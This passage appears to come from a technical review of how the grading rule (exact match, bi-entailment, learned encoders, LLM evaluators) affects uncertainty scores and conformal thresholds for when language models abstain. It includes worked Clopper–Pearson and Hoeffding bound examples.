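*Anchor and Check* compared bi-entailment with exact match on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions from search queries. Eight models answered 1,000 questions from each dataset. Switching from exact match to bi-entailment lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method that relied on agreement between answers. The AUROC of semantic entropy with five samples fell from 0.824 to 0.808, and that of the paper's own method, which checks one answer against a second prompt and a second model, fell from 0.837 to 0.820.

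The entailment model was a small version of DeBERTa, chosen because the larger one was too slow for about 297,000 pairs. The small model merged 9,812 of them. Of the 16 merges that the paper's audit found clearly wrong, ten joined short proper names or similar terms from TriviaQA, such as "bagpuss" and "casper", two characters from children's television and comics. A larger model might avoid most of these errors. The paper did not test whether they caused the drop in AUROC.

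The grading may have helped exact match too. The labels came from the datasets' lists of accepted names, whichever rule grouped the answers. If a right answer used a wording missing from the list, the grader would mark it incorrect, and exact match would tend to make a similar error by putting it in a group of its own. The experiment shows that a small entailment model can't be relied on to improve on exact match for short answers, but human labels could shrink or reverse the difference.

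Ye and colleagues found that entailment grouped function calls substantially worse than exact string matching did. They attribute this to entailment being the wrong relation for structured output, since two calls can do the same thing with their arguments in a different order, and changing one digit can send money to the wrong account. They instead parsed each call into a syntax tree, which represents its structure, and grouped calls with matching trees. Averaged over eight models, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.72 to 0.74 on the combined set of answerable requests. It did better than exact match on eight of ten sets of tasks, though the gains were small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

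Ye and colleagues also graded the calls by matching syntax trees, so the grouping and the grading used the same relation. A parser makes far fewer mistakes than an entailment model, so the two steps are less likely to share errors. In any case, semantic entropy did not outperform the log-probability of the most likely call, which needs only one sample and reached 0.76 on the same requests. One reason is that the models rarely varied their calls in meaning, and no grouping rule can reveal a mistake that all ten samples share. Ten samples formed 3.4 groups on average, compared with 6.4 for questions from Natural Questions.

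*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* argues that uncertainty scores are held back by how they compare answers. It splits each score into an operator, which measures how far two answers agree, and an aggregator, which combines the pairwise results into one number. Semantic entropy uses an entailment model as its operator and the entropy of the groups of answers as its aggregator. Most earlier work tried new aggregators but kept an existing operator. Entailment models often gave low scores to correct answers of different lengths, so the paper introduces a model trained to replace them.

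The replacement is an encoder, a network that reads the question with one answer and returns a vector. The similarity of two answers is the inner product of their vectors. To get training data, the researchers sampled several answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each NQ-Open question and had a larger Qwen model label them as correct or incorrect. Each training example consists of a right answer a, another right answer p, and a wrong answer n to the same question. The encoder is penalised by

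max(0, sim(a, n) − sim(a, p) + 0.2),

so the penalty disappears once the two right answers are more similar to each other than the first is to the wrong one, by a margin of at least 0.2. Because both answers concern the same topic, and often have the same sentence structure, the encoder has to learn which words carry the fact.

The researchers put this encoder into four existing kinds of score and tested them on 18 combinations of model and dataset, some with models that read images. It improved the result in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. The encoder also takes less computation, because ten answers need ten passes, while comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 runs of an entailment model.

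The gain of 8 points covers many settings and is much larger than the differences between grouping rules in the other two studies, but it does not show that the encoder would make a good grader. The training treats all right answers to a question as equivalent, which fails for questions such as "Name three cities in Europe". It also includes no pairs of wrong answers, so the encoder gets no direct training in recognising when two wrong answers agree. Because an LLM judge supplied the training labels, the encoder may also have learned some of that judge's biases. Testing it with labels from a similar judge could then favour it, just as grading with an entailment model can favour semantic entropy.

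## Effect on when a model abstains

A designer who lets a model abstain usually wants it to answer as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate below a target, such as one wrong answer in ten. The grading rule determines which answers count as errors, so it affects the threshold the designer chooses for abstaining.

### Choosing a threshold from a calibration set

*COIN* calls the grading rule an *admission function*, because it determines which answers to admit as correct. The method needs a calibration set, a sample of questions with reference answers that resembles the questions the model will face later. It has five steps:

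1. The model answers every calibration question, and each answer gets an uncertainty score.
2. The admission function compares each answer with its reference and labels it correct or incorrect.
3. For each candidate threshold t, a program counts the m answers with uncertainty at or below t, and the w errors among them. The observed error rate is w/m.
4. The program computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate at that threshold.
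5. It keeps the largest threshold at which the bound is no higher than the target α, provided that the bound at every smaller threshold is no higher either.

The bound in step 4 allows for the chance that the calibration set contains unusually few of the questions that the model gets wrong. The designer picks a small probability δ, usually 5%, and the bound must be at least as high as the true error rate with probability 1 − δ. *COIN* gives two ways to calculate the bound.

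The *Clopper–Pearson bound* is the highest error rate R at which w or fewer errors among m answers would still have a probability of at least δ. If w is less than m, it is the solution of

Σ C(m, i) Rⁱ (1 − R)^(m − i) = δ,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to w and C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of m. A statistics library can look it up as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and m − w.

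The *Hoeffding bound* adds a fixed margin to the observed error rate:

R = w/m + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

With δ = 0.05 and m = 1,000, the Hoeffding margin is 3.9 percentage points, however many errors there are. The Hoeffding bound takes less computation than the Clopper–Pearson bound but is never tighter. For 80 errors in 1,000 answers, the Hoeffding bound is 11.9% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 9.6%. For 8 errors in 100 answers, they are 20.2% and 14.0%.

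The condition on smaller thresholds in step 5 stops the search from choosing a threshold that passed by chance. A program moving up a fixed list of thresholds can get past the first unsafe one only if the bound at that threshold is too low, which happens with probability at most δ.

Taken literally, the condition is hard to meet because the smallest thresholds retain very few answers. Even with no errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound stays above 10% until a threshold retains 29 answers. The condition is easier to meet with semantic entropy, because many answers have an entropy of zero and the smallest threshold retains all of them. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) considers only thresholds that retain at least 20 answers. For question answering, it still counts errors by exact match.

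### The test on TriviaQA

*COIN* reports tests on 2,000 TriviaQA questions with five language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The uncertainty score was semantic entropy from ten sampled answers. By default, the admission function accepted an answer if its embedding similarity to the reference was above 0.7. Each of 100 trials split the questions at random, calibrated the threshold on one half and measured the error rate on the other, with δ = 0.05.

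For all five models, the mean error rate stayed just below the target with the Clopper–Pearson bound and further below it with the looser Hoeffding bound.

The researchers then replaced the similarity cutoff with bi-entailment, using DeBERTa-large and the strict rule. The mean error rate again stayed below the target with both bounds, even when they calibrated on only a tenth of the questions, although the error rate then varied more between splits. Three other uncertainty scores gave the same result with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

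The guarantee is that at least 95% of calibration sets produce a safe threshold. A mean below the target is limited evidence for this, because the mean could stay below the target even if a third of the splits went over it. Some splits will also go over by chance, because the test half is a limited sample.

Calibrating on fewer questions can reduce coverage even when it does not raise the error rate. A tenth of the data is 200 questions, for which the Hoeffding margin is at least 8.7 points. With that margin, even a model that never made a mistake could not be shown to meet a 5% error target.

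The bi-entailment results include the error rate but not how many answers the model still gave. For its main comparisons, *COIN* reports *power*, the share of correct test answers that the model gives instead of abstaining. On TriviaQA with an 11% target, one model gave 56% of its correct answers, 21 points more than with conformal alignment, an earlier method. The admission function determines which answers count as correct when power is calculated. If it wrongly rejects a right answer, that answer is left out of the calculation, so power doesn't measure how many right answers are lost to such errors.

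### Errors as the grader counts them

The guarantee limits how often the admission function would mark new answers wrong, not how often a person would. It would hold even if the function accepted every answer or judged each one by a coin toss. If the function accepted every answer, the model would, with enough calibration data, answer every question and meet any target. If it tossed a coin, it would mark about half of the answers wrong at every threshold, so the model would almost always abstain when the target was well below 50%.

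In the TriviaQA test, the same function labelled the calibration answers and the test answers, so the test checks the statistical method but not whether the labels are accurate. *SAFER* (2025), a related method that samples several answers and then filters them, also kept errors below its targets, whether the correctness rule was ROUGE-L, entailment or a language model. These rules can disagree about which answers are right, so success with all three is not evidence that any is accurate.

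*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) requires researchers to fix the correctness rule before calibration and keep it unchanged during evaluation, because otherwise the promised error rate no longer applies. But people who read the model's answers will judge correctness by their own standards, which may differ from the calibration rule.

Suppose a threshold retains 1,000 calibration answers, of which 80 are wrong. The grader marks all 80 as wrong but also rejects 92 of the 920 right answers (10%). It therefore counts 172 errors, an observed error rate of 17.2% instead of 8%. Adding the Hoeffding margin gives a bound of 21.1%, so the threshold fails a 15% target. With human labels, the bound would have been 11.9% and the threshold would have passed.

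Now suppose that 120 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the grader accepts half of them along with every correct answer. The observed error rate is then 60 in 1,000, or 6%, with an upper bound of 9.9%. The threshold passes a 10% target, although the true error rate is 12%.

| Case and labels | Errors in 1,000 | Hoeffding bound | Clopper–Pearson bound | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
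| False rejections, human labels | 80 | 11.9% | 9.6% | 15% | pass |
| False rejections, grader's labels | 172 | 21.1% | 19.3% | 15% | fail |
| False acceptances, human labels | 120 | 15.9% | 13.8% | 10% | fail |
| False acceptances, grader's labels | 60 | 9.9% | 7.4% | 10% | pass |

False rejections reduce coverage, because the model has to abstain on questions it could have answered within the target error rate. False acceptances mean that users see more wrong answers than that target allows. When the reference is true and complete, errors that come from the definition of bi-entailment only reduce coverage, but an entailment model's mistakes can cause both problems.

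The tighter Clopper–Pearson bound does not change any of the four results, and neither would a less cautious method. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets thresholds for language models that judge which of two responses is better. Its method needs no confidence bound and passes a threshold if the number of errors is at least one below α times the number of retained judgments. This limits the error rate on average over calibration sets, not for 95% of them. For 1,000 answers and a 15% target, it would allow 149 errors, so the grader's 172 errors would still fail. For a 10% target it would allow 99, so the 60 errors would still pass. In the paper's tests, which used human preferences as labels, the error rate was 9.7% to 9.9% for a 10% target.

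### How false rejections reduce coverage

In the next example, a designer searches over several thresholds with 2,000 calibration answers, a 20% target and Hoeffding bounds with δ = 0.05. At every threshold, the grader rejects 10% of the right answers and accepts no wrong ones.

| Answers retained | Wrong answers | Right answers falsely rejected | Bound with human labels | Bound with the grader's labels |
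|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 49 | 7.5% | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 94 | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 135 | 13.2% | 22.2% |
| 2,000 | 320 | 168 | 18.7% | 27.1% |

The grader mislabels fewer than one answer in ten, but using its labels halves the model's coverage. The model could answer all 2,000 questions with human labels, but with the grader's it answers only the 1,000 on which it is least uncertain. Of the 1,000 answers it withholds, 740 are right and 260 are wrong.

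Let e be the true error rate among the retained answers, and let f and g be the grader's false-rejection and false-acceptance rates on those answers. The observed error rate is

f + (1 − f − g)e.

If the model made no errors, its observed error rate would still be f, the share of correct answers that bi-entailment rejects. Raising the confidence threshold cannot lower that rate unless f also falls, so no target below f can be met reliably. In the software study by Stuhlmann and colleagues, bi-entailment rejected an estimated 45% of the correct answers. If that rate held at every level of uncertainty, even a target error rate of 40% would make an error-free model abstain on nearly every question.

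f may be lower among answers with low semantic entropy. If a model adds a different detail each time it answers a question, the semantic entropy for that question is high, so a strict threshold removes many of the answers that bi-entailment would wrongly reject. Evaluators should therefore estimate f and g from the retained answers, not the whole dataset.

A designer who knows f and g can adjust the target instead of the labels. If the true error rate must be at most 15%, and f = 0.10 and g = 0, the observed rate can be as high as 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 23.5%. The first example, with a bound of 21.1%, would then pass. In the second example, g = 0.5 lowers the target for the observed rate from 10% to 5%, so the bound of 9.9% would fail. The designer would also have to add the margins of error in the estimates of f and g.

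Labeling some retained answers by hand and ignoring the grader can also be simpler. If a designer fixes the threshold in advance, checks 100 random retained answers and finds 8 errors, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is 14.0%, which meets a 15% target.

The model can also limit how low the error rate goes. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds from the observed error rate without adding a confidence bound. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate below 15% unless the model abstained on almost everything. Phillips and colleagues attribute such failures to confidently wrong answers, where semantic entropy is near zero because the model repeats the same mistake in every sample.

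On a plot of error rate against coverage, confident right answers that the grader falsely rejects would look the same as confident wrong answers. The two problems need different remedies. Phillips and colleagues added a classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations, which generally improved the results. But if the grader's mistakes caused the error floor, training such a classifier on its labels could teach it to flag right answers as errors. Reading a few dozen of the "errors" with the lowest uncertainty should show which problem is present.

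### Using human labels to limit the damage

Lee and colleagues account for the grader's mistakes in their guarantee. Their target concerns only whether the model's answer entails the reference, not the reverse. People labelled this relation for 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, all to questions from Natural Questions. A DeBERTa model then labelled thousands more answers.

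Their method starts from an identity. With every term expressed as a share of the retained answers,

true error = false acceptances − false rejections + observed error.

In the first example above, this is 0 − 9.2% + 17.2% = 8%. In the second, it is 6% − 0 + 6% = 12%.

None of the terms on the right is known exactly for future answers, so Lee and colleagues bound each one. They use the human labels to choose an entailment cutoff that keeps false acceptances below a limit, and to find a lower bound on false rejections that almost certainly holds. The automatically labelled answers give an upper bound on the observed error. If the bounds were 1% for false acceptances, 8% for false rejections and 21.1% for observed error, the true error would be at most 1 − 8 + 21.1 = 14.1%, which would rescue the first example. Subtracting the false rejections lets the model answer more questions, and the false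 acceptances are added so that the error stays within the limit promised to users.

The method was tested with a 25% target and an allowed failure probability of 2%. The table compares it with thresholds based on exact match, for two uncertainty scores. In the error rates, an answer counts as an error if it did not entail the reference.

| Labels used for calibration | GPT-3.5: error | GPT-3.5: answered | Alpaca: error | Alpaca: answered |
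|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, with answer probability as the score | 13% | 55% | 4% | 16% |
| Exact match, with agreement between samples as the score | 9% | 53% | 5% | 26% |
| Human labels plus DeBERTa | 16% | 73% | 7% | 32% |

None of the exact-match runs could certify the 25% error target during calibration, although their error rates turned out to be 13% or lower. Exact match counted so many right answers as errors that the target seemed unattainable. The method with entailment labels met the target and answered more questions.

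The labels account for only part of the gain, because the method in the last row can also combine both uncertainty scores. A simpler version that used only human labels answered 75% of the questions with GPT-3.5 and 30% with Alpaca. The error rates of 16% and 7% are well below 25%, so the bounds were conservative and the models could have answered more questions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound may be needed, especially for Alpaca.

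The guarantee still depends on what the human labels mean. One-way entailment allows an answer to add false claims, so the guaranteed error rate does not count them as errors. The labels may also be looser than the definition. In one of the paper's examples, the reference gives the release date of a film about Benjamin Button as 25 December 2008. The paper marks an answer that gives only the year 2008 as correct, although a year does not entail a full date.

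Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, correct for false acceptances only. They call the grading rule a *match function*, and it accepts an answer whose similarity to the reference reaches a cutoff. Every wrong answer is either one that the match function marks wrong or one that it falsely accepts, so

true error ≤ observed error + false acceptances.

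This is the identity from Lee and colleagues without the term for false rejections. Raising the cutoff can only reduce false acceptances, so the researchers can check a small sample of answers by hand and choose a cutoff that keeps the expected false acceptance rate below a set margin. Adding that margin to the observed error gives a conservative estimate of the true error.

For TriviaQA, the match function accepted an answer if it contained at least half of the reference's words. A check of 100 pairs of answers and references found no mistakes, which gave a margin of 1 percentage point. Matching was harder on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, because the model often explained its reasoning at length. On 100 pairs from this dataset, token F1 with a cutoff made 45 mistakes and the word-overlap rule made 13. Prompting a language model to rate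 similarity on a numerical scale, with a cutoff of 7, reduced the mistakes to 4 and gave a margin of 5 percentage points.

These margins hold on average over samples of hand-checked pairs, so a designer who wants 95% confidence needs wider ones. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the mistake rate is 3.0% if 100 pairs contain no mistakes, and 8.9% if they contain 4.

In the second example above, 6% of the retained answers were false acceptances. A margin of at least 6 points would raise the observed error to 12% or more, and the threshold would correctly fail the 10% target. The margin does not help in the first example, where the grader has already counted too many errors. For bi-entailment, whose mistakes are mainly false rejections, the margin protects users but does not recover the lost coverage.

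Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also measure errors differently from *COIN*. They divide the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions, including those the model abstains on. If a model answers half of the questions and gets 10% of those answers wrong, its error rate is 5% by their measure and 10% by *COIN*'s. A given target error rate is therefore easier to meet by their measure, and a model can meet it by abstaining more, without becoming more accurate on the questions it answers.

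### A comparison of three admission functions

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, measured how much coverage depends on the admission function. Their system uses an LLM judge to check another model's answers without seeing a reference. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it abstains. The calibration set has references, which the admission function uses to label each answer as right or wrong. A verdict that disagrees with this label counts as an error.

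The experiment compared exact match, token F1 with a cutoff of 0.5, and an LLM evaluator that sees the references. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and Qwen3-14B judged them. The table shows coverage, which here means the share of answers on which the judge gave a verdict, for error targets of 15% and 20%.

| Dataset | Exact match: 15%, 20% | Token F1: 15%, 20% | LLM evaluator: 15%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
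| TriviaQA | 97%, 100% | 72%, 98% | 98%, 100% |
| NQ-Open | 0%, 11% | 0%, 0% | 56%, 81% |
| PopQA | 100%, 100% | 99%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| HotpotQA | 3%, 57% | 4%, 47% | 64%, 86% |

The mean error rate stayed within the target in every case, as the theory predicts for any fixed admission function. But on NQ-Open with a 15% target, the judge gave a verdict on 56% of the answers with one set of labels and on none with the other two. The choice of admission function hardly mattered on PopQA.

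Badshah and colleagues attribute the gap to string matching, which tends to reject correct answers that are worded differently. When the judge correctly accepts such an answer, its verdict counts as an error. This is probably the main reason, but it does not explain why token F1 did worse than exact match on TriviaQA. With the usual definitions, a token F1 cutoff of 0.5 accepts every exact match and some other answers, so it should reject fewer correct answers. Some of those other answers were probably wrong, and the judge's correct rejections of them would then count as errors.

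Higher coverage does not prove that the LLM evaluator's labels were better, either. The evaluator was Qwen2.5-7B, from the same family as the judge and the model that wrote the answers. If the evaluator and the judge make the same mistake, they agree on a wrong verdict and the observed error rate is too low. The evaluator's prompt also allows extra explanation as long as the final answer matches a reference, so an answer with false additions could pass. The comparison has no human labels, so it cannot show how much of the extra coverage was justified.

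The statistical method can reduce coverage as much as the labels can. Badshah and colleagues use a bound that is valid for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, one for each stage of judging, but in their main results they search for the pair with the highest coverage. Correcting for this search reduced coverage on NQ-Open from 82% to 5% at a 20% target, with Qwen3-8B as the judge and the LLM evaluator's labels. They regard the correction as far too cautious, because neighbouring thresholds retain almost the same answers, and the uncorrected version stayed within its targets in their tests.

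The experiment did not include bi-entailment. With an accurate entailment model, bi-entailment would accept many of the rewordings that string matching rejects, but it would reject longer answers that the LLM evaluator's prompt allows. Its coverage on NQ-Open would therefore probably fall between that of string matching and that of the LLM evaluator, and would be closer to that of string matching if the answering model often adds detail.
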